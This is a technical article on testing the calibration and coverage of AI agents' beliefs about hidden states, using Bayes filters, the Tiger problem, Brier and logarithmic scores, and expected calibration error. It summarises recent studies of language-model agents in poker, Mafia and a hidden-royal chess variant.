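# Calibration and coverage tests for the beliefs of AI decision systems

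## Hidden states, beliefs, and what it means for a probability to be right

Calibration and coverage tests compare the probabilities a forecaster states with what turns out to be true. Weather forecasters were among the first to use them. The tests apply just as well to an AI agent, a program that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal, because agents nearly always have to act without observing everything that matters. For example, a poker program cannot observe its opponent's cards, and a diagnostic system observes symptoms and test results but not the disease. A *hidden state* is a fact that is relevant to the agent's choice but that the agent cannot observe directly. The agent's *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, given what it has observed and done so far.

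Hidden states occur in ordinary software work. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that calls an online service and gets several timeouts in a row. The service may be down for good or only limiting how often anyone can call it, and the timeouts look the same either way. If the agent records "service failed", it stops calling and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Keeping a probability on each explanation gives it a reason to try again.

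### How a belief should change

The standard mathematical description of such situations is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research to a wide AI readership. It now has applications in robotics, healthcare and planning (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*). At each moment the world is in one of a set of states. The agent picks an action, which brings a reward or penalty and may change the state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent then receives an observation, which is more likely in some states than in others, but never sees the state itself. One run from start to finish is an *episode*.

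Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into a state estimator, which keeps the belief up to date, and a policy, which turns the belief into an action. A properly computed belief contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the current state, so the policy needs nothing else. Because the policy relies only on the belief, even a perfect policy will fail if the belief is bad, which is why Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, argues for testing beliefs separately from actions and results. Many language-model agents have no separate estimator to test. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes a common design in which the agent appends each action and observation to a text log, and whatever belief it has stays implicit until someone asks for it.

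The correct way to update a belief is the Bayes filter, and it has two steps. The *predict* step works out where the action may have moved the world:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′. The *correct* step then weights each state by how likely it was to produce the observation o, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

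b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · b̄(s′) / Σᵤ Z(o | u, a) · b̄(u)

Z(o | s′, a) is the chance of observing o in state s′ after action a, and the sum in the denominator runs over all states u. When T, Z and the starting probabilities are known and the arithmetic is exact, the result is the *exact posterior*.

A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows both the prediction and correction steps. A corridor has four squares, and the third is the goal. The agent recognises the goal when standing on it, but the other three squares look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into a wall stays put. Suppose the agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of squares 1, 2 and 4, moves east, and does not see the goal. The prediction step gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four squares. The correction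 step sets the goal square to 0 and divides the other probabilities by their sum, 0.667, which gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74.

The predict step is easy to leave out by mistake. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, report that an earlier version of their algorithm inadvertently did so, and that this makes the posterior wrong whenever actions can change the state. In the corridor, the three ordinary squares look alike, so correction alone would leave the agent's belief at 1/3 on each of them however long it walked east.

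### The Tiger problem

*Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) describes a still smaller environment that has become a standard test case. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other, with equal probability. The agent can open a door or listen. If it listens, it hears a sound from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side with probability 0.15. In the 1998 paper, the agent loses 1 point for listening, gains 10 for opening the door with the reward, and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. After the agent opens either door, the problem resets with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door. Chattopadhayay and Halder have since given the same problem to agents built on a language model.

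Listening does not move the tiger, so only the correct step matters. The agent starts at 0.5 for each side. If it hears the tiger on the left, its probability for the left becomes

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

and if a second sound also comes from the left, it becomes

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97.

A second sound from the right would instead cancel the first and return the belief to exactly 0.5.

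| Sounds heard | Exact posterior for "tiger on the left" | Expected payoff of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| left, right | 0.50 | −45 |

With one action left, the agent should open a door rather than listen only if it is more than 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other door. For an agent that keeps playing indefinitely and values later rewards slightly less, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best rule is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If the sounds are right only 65% of the time, the required lead grows to five.

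### Calibration, coverage and two scores

An agent is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out true. The textbook illustration is rain: of all the days on which a forecaster says 30%, it should rain on 30%. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, write the two-outcome version as

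E[Y | f(X) = p] = p, for every p that the forecaster uses,

where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and f(X) is the stated probability. With more than two possible states there are several ways to extend the definition. One can check each state's probability separately, or group cases by the entire distribution, which quickly leaves too few cases in each group. Derr and colleagues tried for some time to list every variant in the literature and gave up.

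An agent in the Tiger problem will be miscalibrated if it assumes the sounds are right 85% of the time when the true figure is 65%. After two sounds from the left, it gives a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. The tiger is actually there in about 78% of such cases, so opening the right-hand door loses nearly 15 points on average instead of gaining the 6.7 the agent expects. Analysts often summarize gaps like this in a single number, the expected calibration error.

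*Coverage* applies the same idea to sets of states. A credible set is a set of states, or an interval for a quantity, to which the belief gives a stated total probability. Its coverage is the fraction of cases in which it contains the truth. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) mentions forecasters who said there was a 75% chance that the day's maximum temperature in Denver would lie between 63 and 67 °F. Such intervals should contain the actual maximum on 75% of days. In the corridor, after two moves east, squares 2 and 4 together hold exactly 90% of the belief. Over many runs that reach this point, the agent should be on one of those two squares 90% of the time.

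Both definitions apply to groups of cases. A *proper score* instead attaches a penalty to each belief once the true state is known, and it does so in such a way that the agent gets the lowest penalty on average by reporting what it believes. The Brier score goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau after more than half a century of argument over how to grade forecasts. For a belief b over several states it is

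Brier = Σₛ (b(s) − 1[s is the true state])²

where the bracketed term is 1 for the true state and 0 for the rest. Suppose the agent has heard one sound from the left and states 0.85 for the left and 0.15 for the right. If the tiger is on the left, the score is (0.85 − 1)² + (0.15 − 0)² = 0.045. If it is on the right, the score is 1.445. Some sources, among them the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, square only the error on a single yes-or-no event, which halves these figures, so scores from two papers are not always comparable.

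The logarithmic score is −log b(true state). With natural logarithms, the same belief scores 0.163 if the tiger is on the left and 1.897 if it is on the right. In practice, the logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. It grows without limit as the probability on the true state approaches zero, while the Brier score never exceeds 2.

The agent cannot improve its average on either score by exaggerating its confidence. After one sound, reporting its true belief of 0.85 gives an average Brier score of 0.85 × 0.045 + 0.15 × 1.445 = 0.255. Claiming 0.97 would worsen the average to 0.284, and claiming 0.7 would worsen it to 0.30.

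### What a single outcome can settle

Suppose the agent hears one sound from the left and states a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, but the tiger is on the right. The agent has not necessarily made a mistake, since one that reasons perfectly will see this outcome in 15 of every 100 such cases. A tiger on the left would not have shown that 0.85 was correct either, because that outcome is also consistent with 0.6 or 0.99. A single outcome refutes the agent's belief only if the agent gave the true state probability zero. Outcomes are also an unreliable guide to whether a decision was good. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) gives this as a reason to distrust win rates in card games, where poor decisions still win some hands.

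Any test that relies on outcomes therefore requires someone to choose a collection of cases. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) explains that the true probability of an individual case generally cannot be known, so one reasons from a group that includes it. The usual group is every case that received the same stated probability, but other groups are legitimate and can give a different result. Dawid considers a forecaster who treats days as independent and predicts rain at roughly its frequency so far. If rain tends to follow rain, these forecasts can still pass the ordinary calibration test, but they fail when tested only on days after a wet day. Dawid's one restriction is that the cases must be chosen using only information available before the outcome. Otherwise a critic could select only the dry days and conclude that it never rains when the forecaster says 30%.

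### Three standards for a belief

When people say that a probability is right they may mean any of three things, and an agent can satisfy one without the others.

People who call a probability right may mean that it agrees with *outcome frequencies*, which is what calibration and coverage tests check. These tests need a record of stated beliefs and true states but no model of the environment, so this is the most widely usable standard. The true states can still be hard to obtain. Dixon studied an agent that inferred whether financial markets were in a regime such as "recession" or "crisis". Nobody observes these regimes, even afterwards, so Dixon constructed labels from later returns and treated the resulting calibration figures as approximate.

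A probability may also be called right if it agrees with the *exact posterior*. This standard applies to each belief separately and requires the correct model but no outcomes. A simulator has the correct model. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), the simulator lists every possible hidden target and computes the exact posterior before each step. In one task, an object lies under one of several cups. If the evidence leaves cups 2 and 4 possible, an agent that names only cup 4 has too narrow a belief, even if the object is under cup 4. Outside simulators the posterior is usually unavailable, as Dixon acknowledges, because nobody can write down the probability of every email, document or web page that an agent might read.

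Kingston and colleagues applied this standard to three fairly small, non-reasoning language models in five simple games. At each decision, they asked the model for its belief about the opponent's hidden state and measured how much probability would have to move to turn that belief into the posterior (half the sum of the absolute differences). This distance averaged 0.25 to 0.29 for the models, compared with about 0.34 for spreading probability evenly over the possibilities. A baseline that never updated its starting probabilities came closer than the models, at 0.17 to 0.23. They computed the posterior by assuming that the opponent plays close to the game-theoretic optimum, which was exactly true of only one of the four opponents, so some of the measured distance may reflect a different view of the opponent rather than bad arithmetic.

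The remaining sense is coherence, which means obeying the laws of probability. Dawid explains it through bets. An agent that gives an event probability π should regard π as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and it is incoherent if someone can combine bets it regards as fair into a certain loss. Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem gives probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left and 0.30 to it being on the right. It would pay 1.15 for two tickets that together always return 1, a certain loss of 0.15. Coherence can be tested without outcomes or a model, but it guarantees little about whether the probabilities match the world. The agent that overrates its hearing is coherent, because its probabilities sum to 1 and its updates follow Bayes' rule exactly, but it is wrong 22% of the time when it claims to be wrong 3% of the time.

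Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster that learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, whatever its record so far. He regarded this result as an embarrassment for the theory of coherence. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that the expectation is weaker without such feedback. A forecaster that treats a set of events as interchangeable then expects to be calibrated on them only if it also regards them as independent. In either case, an agent's calibration still needs to be checked, even if the agent expects to be calibrated.

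If the hidden states really arise as the model assumes, exact posteriors are calibrated and their credible sets have the right coverage, as *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the documentation for the statistics software Stan, explains. But calibrated probabilities need not be exact posteriors, and *Beyond calibration* (2022) describes the belief that they must be as a common confusion. A calibrated probability need only equal the *average* of the true posteriors over all the cases that receive it. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) gives the example of a predictor that assigns 50% to heads, either because it has learned that the coin is fair or because it cannot distinguish between two coins with opposite biases.

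In the Tiger problem, the equivalent of that predictor is an agent that assigns probability 0.5 to the tiger being on the left, whatever it hears. All its predictions fall into one group, labelled 0.5, and the tiger is on the left in half of those cases, so the agent is perfectly calibrated. But after one sound the exact posterior is either 0.85 or 0.15, so the agent's belief is always off by 0.35. After two sounds, the posterior is 0.97 or 0.03 about three times in four, and the belief is then off by 0.47.

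Proper scores do detect this difference. After one sound, the agent's Brier score is 0.5, while the exact filter's averages 0.255. Both agents are calibrated, so their scores differ only because they learn different amounts from the sound. Dixon therefore oversimplifies in presenting proper scores as the way to evaluate calibration.

Probabilities can differ from the true posterior without leading to worse decisions. *Beyond calibration* constructs a classifier whose probabilities never match the true posterior but which still makes the best possible decisions, because each probability falls on the correct side of the decision threshold. But the agent that always reports 0.5 would make worse decisions if it acted on that belief. Opening either door would have an expected payoff of −45 at that belief, so the agent would keep listening, with a payoff of −1 each time, and never open a door.

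## Recording an agent's beliefs and pairing them with the true state

A calibration test needs a record of *scored beliefs*, each of which pairs a belief the agent stated with the true hidden state at that moment. An entry for the Tiger problem might be "0.85 left, 0.15 right; tiger on the left". The true state is easiest to get in a game or simulator, because the software has to track it to run. The researcher must also decide how and when to ask the agent for its beliefs, and what to do with answers that make no sense. These choices can change a score more than switching to a different model.

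### Ways of asking

If there are only a few possible states, the agent can give a probability for each. Kingston and colleagues asked for this in their card and dice games, where the opponent's hidden card or die has between two and six possible values. When a full list would be too long, researchers often ask for the probabilities of the few most likely states, plus one probability for all the others combined. They may instead ask for a single best guess and a confidence in it. This is enough to check whether guesses made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, but it doesn't show how the agent divides the other 20%.

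Evaluators can also read the belief from the model's output probabilities instead of using its report. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, asked models which of 20 cards a poker opponent was most likely to hold. They rescaled the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "20" to sum to 1 and used these as the belief, so one short question gave a complete distribution.

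The token probability of an answer depends heavily on the text that comes before it, so it may not be a more objective measure than the confidence a model reports. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) collected five open models' answers to questions from four datasets. It held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and measured the answer's token probability in different contexts. The probability averaged 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability.

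Kim and Kang then compared stated and token confidence by expected calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy. After the bare question, the errors of the two kinds of confidence differed by 0.304, and changing the context changed that difference by 0.287. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the context reversed which kind was better calibrated. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. Kim and Kang also insist that the stated confidence, the token probability and the correctness label must all concern the same answer. If a hidden state can change, all three must also concern the same moment.

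### Unreadable answers and unnamed states

Agents do not always answer in the form requested, and most of the data can be lost as a result. Sobotka and colleagues found models writing probabilities as fractions such as 4/6, which ordinary software for reading structured data rejects, but they noticed early and lost no data. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked small open models for their confidence in answers to classification and reasoning questions. With one wording of the prompt, software could read fewer than 1% of Mistral-7B's confidence reports on two of the five datasets, though the model's reports were usually readable with other wordings. Averaged over wordings, the readable share would be 60–70%, which sounds tolerable, but the calibration figure would silently omit 20–25% of the answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore report the readable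 share for each combination of model, dataset and wording, and leave combinations below 80% out of their averages.

A model can give a readable answer that still assigns probability to something impossible. In Leduc poker, a small game with two cards of each of three ranks, a player who can see both cards of one rank knows that the opponent does not hold it. Kingston and colleagues told the models to give such a rank zero probability. Even so, in 5–10% of beliefs the ranks with positive probability differed from those in the exact posterior, almost always because the model had put some probability on an impossible rank. Of the eight kinds of defect found in the belief records, two came from the models and four came from the measuring software. Kingston and colleagues also withheld 57 of 180 belief scores and gave a reason for each. In some of these cases, the model had given the same belief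 and action however the situation changed.

When an agent names only its top candidates, the scorer must decide how to treat the remaining probability. Suppose the opponent has 12 pieces, one of them secretly royal. The agent gives 0.6 to one piece, 0.2 to another and 0.2 to "some other piece", and the royal piece is one of the ten it did not name.

| What the scorer does with the remaining 0.2 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
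|---|---|---|
| Treats "some other piece" as a single outcome | 1.04 | 1.61 |
| Spreads it evenly over the ten unnamed pieces | 1.36 | 3.91 |
| Discards it | 1.40 | infinite |
| Discards it and rescales the other two to sum to 1 | 1.63 | infinite |

The agent's answer is the same in every row. A uniform belief, which gives each piece 1/12, has a logarithmic score of 2.48. The agent's score is better than this in the first row and worse in the second, but the first comparison is unfair because only the agent's belief is scored with "some other piece" as a single outcome. Scored the same way, the uniform belief drops to 0.18. Spreading the remaining probability evenly is usually safer, because it keeps everything the agent said and allows every belief to be scored over the same 12 states.

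### Asking without disturbing the game

Asking an agent about its beliefs can change what it does next, because it can see its earlier answers when it acts. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) avoids this problem in a tool for studying the party game Mafia, in which a few players secretly belong to the mafia and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. After each public statement, the tool copies the conversation available to each surviving agent, adds questions about the other players' roles to the copy, and records the answers. The agent continues playing from the original, which contains neither the questions nor the answers. The game software assigns the roles, so the researchers can check every guess against the truth.

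Karpov and colleagues searched 113,794 messages in the agents' saved conversations and found no trace of the questions. They also compared games with and without the questions. The mafia won 84 of 120 games with them and 89 of 120 without, a difference of −4.2 percentage points (95% interval −15.3 to +7.1). The games alone could have missed a moderate effect, so the search of the conversations is the stronger evidence.

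They then asked for the agents' suspicions five times at each of nine saved moments. The top suspect differed in 42 of 90 pairs of answers. All the disagreements came from the introductions and the night phase, none from the discussion or voting. Players have very little evidence during introductions, so an agent that must name a top suspect may be choosing arbitrarily among players it suspects equally. Asking the agent for a probability for each player would show these ties.

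The agents could also answer "Unknown", and in the opening round of one batch of 30 games they did so for 91.6% of roles. Among the guesses in this batch with a stated confidence of 80% or more, the average confidence was 89.6% but only 61.4% were correct, so the agents were overconfident when they did guess. The tool's calibration chart leaves out the "Unknown" answers, so an agent gets no credit for giving them in hard cases. One remedy would be to score each "Unknown" as if the agent had stated the odds at the start of the game.

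When the model is asked for its belief also matters. Kingston and colleagues asked in a separate call that did not show the model the action it had just chosen. Many of the decisions they scored came before the opponent had acted, when the correct belief is just the odds of the deal. These easy cases lowered the models' average distance from the posterior, which was 0.25 to 0.29 over all decisions but 0.42 to 0.43 after each player's first decision of the hand. That increase is larger than the 0.04 spread among the three models over all decisions. On the later decisions, the baseline that never updates had a distance of 0.42 to 0.49 and no longer beat the models.

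When a separate call records the belief, the belief prompt and the action prompt may not describe the same situation. In this study, the belief prompt assumed an opponent that nobody could exploit, while the action prompt gave no information about the opponent's skill. The belief prompt also listed the steps for updating the belief, so the scores partly measure how well a model follows instructions.

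### Regent Chess

In Mafia and in most card games, the hidden fact is fixed at the start. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested agents in Regent Chess, a game of his own design in which the hidden fact can change. It follows the rules of chess, except that a player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent. The king begins as the Regent. From the fourth turn, a player may transfer the role to any of their other pieces, and may do so again after 15 more moves. A transfer does not use up the turn, and the opponent is not notified. The software logs every transfer, so Joshi could recover the Regent's position at any point in the game.

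On each turn the agent returned a move and a belief in the same response. The belief was a short list of squares where the enemy Regent might be, each with a probability, and the remaining probability was assigned to "some other opponent piece". The opponent was a fixed program that did not use the agent's beliefs. Most of the results are for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model that Joshi chose for its low cost.

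Joshi looked first at captures. In two batches of games, Flash-Lite made 62 captures on squares to which it had given at least a 50% chance of holding the Regent. The Regent was there in 0 of 22 cases in the first batch and 1 of 40 in the second. Flash-Lite's Brier score at captures was 0.1445, compared with 0.0203 for a uniform belief over the opponent's surviving pieces. Both are single-event scores for whether the captured piece was the Regent. The uniform belief does so well because captured pieces are rarely the Regent, and giving a 1/12 chance to an ordinary piece results in a score of only 0.007.

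The high-confidence captures account for about 99% of the gap between the two scores. Joshi takes this as a sign that the model fails specifically when it acts on a belief, and not merely because it is overconfident in general. That inference is weak because squared error penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, whatever their cause. A wrong prediction of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.81, compared with 0.04 for a wrong prediction of 0.2.

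Joshi reports only the high-confidence captures for four other configurations. The last column gives 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way of showing the uncertainty in a proportion based on few cases.

| Configuration | Correct high-confidence captures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0–39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, up to 4,096 output tokens | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9–49.2% |
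| Gemini 3 Flash, up to 16,384 output tokens | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5–78.5% |

Flash-Lite's interval lies entirely below those of the other three Gemini configurations. The remaining four intervals overlap so much that their order means little. Four of the five rates are below the confidence the models stated, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's is at the bottom of the range it stated, but with 8 or 10 captures even this comparison is rough.

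Flash-Lite does not seem to have based its captures on its beliefs. Of 91 captures that Joshi examined, 73.6% landed on a square that the model had not listed as a candidate. The other 26.4% is close to the 29.2% expected if captures were unrelated to the list, given which pieces were exposed. These figures do not prove that the model ignored its beliefs, because players capture pieces for many reasons and the model may have considered squares that did not fit on a short list. In one game, it assigned a 70% probability to one square and 20% to another, then captured a piece on a third for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the Regent, and the model won, so someone looking only at the result could not have known that the belief was wrong.

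Flash-Lite gave fewer usable answers as the games went on. The share of responses with both a valid move and a valid belief fell from 85.6% in the agent's first 25 moves to 47.8% in the next 25 and 41.0% after that. In ordinary chess with the same response format, the share fell from 85.8% to 65.7% over the first 50 moves, so game length explains part of the decline, and tracking a hidden piece seems to add to the difficulty. Scores for late positions cover only the minority of turns on which the model gave a valid answer. A test on isolated positions would have missed the problem, since 89.3% of answers were valid there, compared with 60.9% in real games.

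Joshi also tried DeepSeek V4 Flash with its reasoning mode off. All its moves were legal and it cost about 28 times less per game than with reasoning on, but only 3.8% of its beliefs were valid. He calls this the worst belief quality of any configuration, although an invalid answer leaves the belief unknown rather than showing that it was bad.

The study has one author, and only Flash-Lite received the full set of measurements. Joshi acknowledges that a separate benchmark, ConfidenceBench, ranked Flash-Lite the worst calibrated of 15 models, so the captures may partly reflect this model's generally poor calibration. The opponent also transferred royal status at nearly random times. Once transfers were possible, no predictor Joshi tested, including a tracker he built for the purpose, reliably beat the uniform belief. The results therefore show unjustified confidence, because an agent with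 so little evidence should have spread its probability widely, but they do not show that a better reasoner would have found the Regent.

### Beliefs scored only when someone acts

Captures are the moments when a belief about the Regent matters most, but they are a biased sample of an agent's beliefs, because players are less likely to leave a piece open to capture if it is the Regent. Suppose that on each of 100 moves an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the Regent being on some square, and the Regent is there on 60 of them, so the agent is calibrated. On 80 of these moves the piece on that square is protected, and 58 of those pieces are the Regent. On the other 20 the opponent has left the piece exposed, and only 2 are the Regent. If the agent captures the exposed pieces and a researcher scores only the captures, the agent's 60% beliefs will appear to be right 10% of the time.

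This is still a valid test. Before stating its belief, the agent could see that the piece was exposed, so the selection meets Dawid's condition that cases be chosen using only information available before the outcome. An agent that used this information would have passed by giving about 0.73 to the protected pieces and 0.10 to the exposed ones. The low figure shows a gap in the agent's reasoning, but it is a poor estimate of how well calibrated the agent is over the whole game.

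Joshi recognised the problem and scored every move as well, pairing each square the model named with whether the Regent was there. Flash-Lite was again worse than the uniform belief, by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second, roughly half the gap of 0.124 at captures. The gap grew to between 0.098 and 0.112 when he dropped more of the early moves. Looking only at captures therefore makes the miscalibration look more severe, but does not fully explain it.

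Even this result depended on which moves counted. An earlier analysis included the opening, when the rules guarantee that the king is still the Regent, and found that the model did as well as the uniform belief. The model's correct answers in the opening hid its later errors. Every-move scoring is also selective, since it covers only valid answers and only the squares that the model named.

Joshi could score every move because the software recorded the Regent throughout. In other settings, the true state may be observed only if the agent acts. A doctor who orders a biopsy only when cancer seems likely will have no results for the patients who seemed healthy, so nobody can use the biopsies to check the doctor's low probabilities of cancer.

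The bias is worse when someone else's action determines whether the true state is recorded. In poker, a player who folds does not have to show any cards. Suppose the exact posterior gives a 0.5 chance that the opponent has a strong hand, and the opponent then folds half of its weak hands and none of its strong ones. Of every 100 hands, 50 strong and 25 weak ones remain to be shown, so 67% of the recorded hands are strong. The posterior of 0.5 was correct but looks much too low. Dawid's condition rules out this kind of selection, because the opponent's decision to fold depended on a card the agent could not see. A simulator avoids the bias by logging the true state with every belief. Outside a simulator, researchers can check the true state in a random sample of cases, selected regardless of what anyone did.

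### Reported beliefs and internal activations

An agent's reports may also differ from what its activations encode. Activations are the numbers that a model computes between reading its input and producing its output. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these numbers that researchers train to predict some fact. Sobotka and colleagues recorded activations from three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) just before each model chose an action in a game with hidden information. They trained probes on some of the games, tested them on the rest, and compared the probes' predictions with the models' own answers to questions about the same hidden facts.

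The probes did better than the models' answers in four of five tasks, including inferring an opponent's strategy and a poker opponent's card. The exception was The Chameleon, a game in which all players but one know a secret word. Sobotka and colleagues could not train an ordinary probe for this task, so they compared the activations with the model's internal representation of each word. The models' answers identified the secret word better than this comparison did, which may be because the method is cruder than a probe.

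The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because a probe learns from hundreds or thousands of games in which it is given the truth, while the model answers without any such practice. Some of the probe's advantage may come from correcting regular biases in the model's estimate. A probe may also work out the hidden fact itself from observations stored in the activations. To test for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on the raw game record. It came close to the probe at estimating how often an opponent played each action, which takes little more than counting. It stayed near chance in tasks that required more inference, such as finding the game's equilibrium strategies, so in those cases the model itself had evidently done some of the inference.

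A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may make little use of it. When Sobotka and colleagues shifted the activations in the direction that the probe associated with a different opponent strategy, the models' choices moved the expected way in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. Their tests measured accuracy, or distance from the true distribution, rather than calibration, so a probe could identify the right card more often than the model's own answer does and still be overconfident.

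Verbal reports improve when the model reasons in writing before it answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this and reported much more accurate beliefs in almost all the tasks. Sobotka and colleagues could not probe these two models because their developers do not release the activations, so it is unknown how much more accurate a probe would be than the models' verbal reports.

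## Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A researcher can test calibration by grouping scored beliefs by stated probability and comparing each group's probability with how often its beliefs were true. Suppose an agent plays 100 hands of a card game and, in each one, states a probability that its opponent holds a strong hand. The agent uses only five different probabilities, and the software logs the opponent's cards.

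| Stated probability | Beliefs | Opponent strong | Observed frequency | Stated minus observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | +0.15 |

A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency (vertical) against the stated probability (horizontal). A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 0.65 and 0.90 fall below the diagonal because those probabilities were too high, and the points for 0.10 and 0.75 lie above it because those were too low.

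The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Take the size of each gap, multiply it by the share of beliefs in that row, and add up the results:

ECE = 0.2 × (0.10 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.11

On average, then, the agent's probabilities are 11 percentage points away from the observed frequencies.

### How bins change the answer

This works because the agent keeps repeating the same five numbers. Probabilities read from a model's output tokens hardly ever repeat, so each would form a group of one, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1. The usual remedy is to sort the beliefs into ranges, or bins, and compare averages:

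ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of beliefs in bin k, n is the total number of beliefs, p̄ₖ is the average stated probability in the bin and ȳₖ is the observed frequency. Equal-width bins each cover the same range of probabilities, and equal-count bins each hold the same number of beliefs. Researchers usually use 10, 15 or 20 bins, but Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) note in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View ...* that there is no agreed rule for how many bins to use or where to place them.

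The choice of bins greatly affects ECE in the card game. Five equal-width bins put 0.65 and 0.75 together in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8. The 40 beliefs in that bin average 0.70, and the opponent was strong in 28 of the 40 hands, which is also 0.70. The errors at 0.65 and 0.75 therefore cancel, and ECE falls from 0.11 to 0.05. Five equal-count bins, with 20 beliefs each, keep the two probabilities apart and give 0.11 again. With a single bin, the average belief is 0.54 and the frequency of strong hands is 0.53, so ECE is 0.01.

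Kängsepp and colleagues prove that computing binned ECE is equivalent to assuming that every belief in a bin is off by the same amount in the same direction, then fitting that amount to the test data. This explains why opposite errors within a bin cancel. The assumption is harmless when a bin is narrow but often false when it is wide. They suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, fitting the corrections on part of the data and keeping the number of bins for which the corrected beliefs best predict the outcomes in the rest.

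Equal-count bins can hide errors that equal-width bins would show. When an agent spreads its belief over 12 chess pieces, most of the probabilities it states are small, so the top one of five equal-count bins might run from 0.1 to 0.9. Opposite errors at 0.4 and 0.8 would then cancel, whereas equal-width bins would keep them apart. Changing the number of bins can also change which of two models looks better calibrated, as it did in two earlier studies cited by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*.

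A reliability diagram can also mislead if each point is drawn at the middle of its bin instead of at the bin's average stated probability, where it belongs. In an example from Kängsepp and colleagues, the stated probabilities in the bin from 0 to 0.1 average 0.02, and the event happens in 8% of cases. The true gap is 0.06, but a point drawn at 0.05, the middle of the bin, appears to be off by only 0.03.

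Errors can cancel even among beliefs with exactly the same stated probability. This happened with Dawid's rain forecaster, whose fault showed up only on days after a wet day. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a "grouping diagram" for detecting such cancellation, which splits each bin into two kinds of case whose frequencies differ as much as possible. The diagram requires information about the cases beyond their stated probabilities.

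### A tiny change that moves ECE by half

Narrower bins reduce cancellation, but removing bins entirely and defining ECE by the exact stated probability makes it sensitive to tiny changes in those probabilities. In the Tiger problem, the agent that always gives probability 0.5 to the tiger being on the left is calibrated, so its exact ECE is 0. Suppose it shifts each probability by 0.001, giving 0.501 whenever the tiger is on the left and 0.499 whenever it is on the right. The tiger is then always on the left in the 0.501 group and never in the 0.499 group, so each group is off by 0.499 and exact ECE rises from 0 to 0.499.

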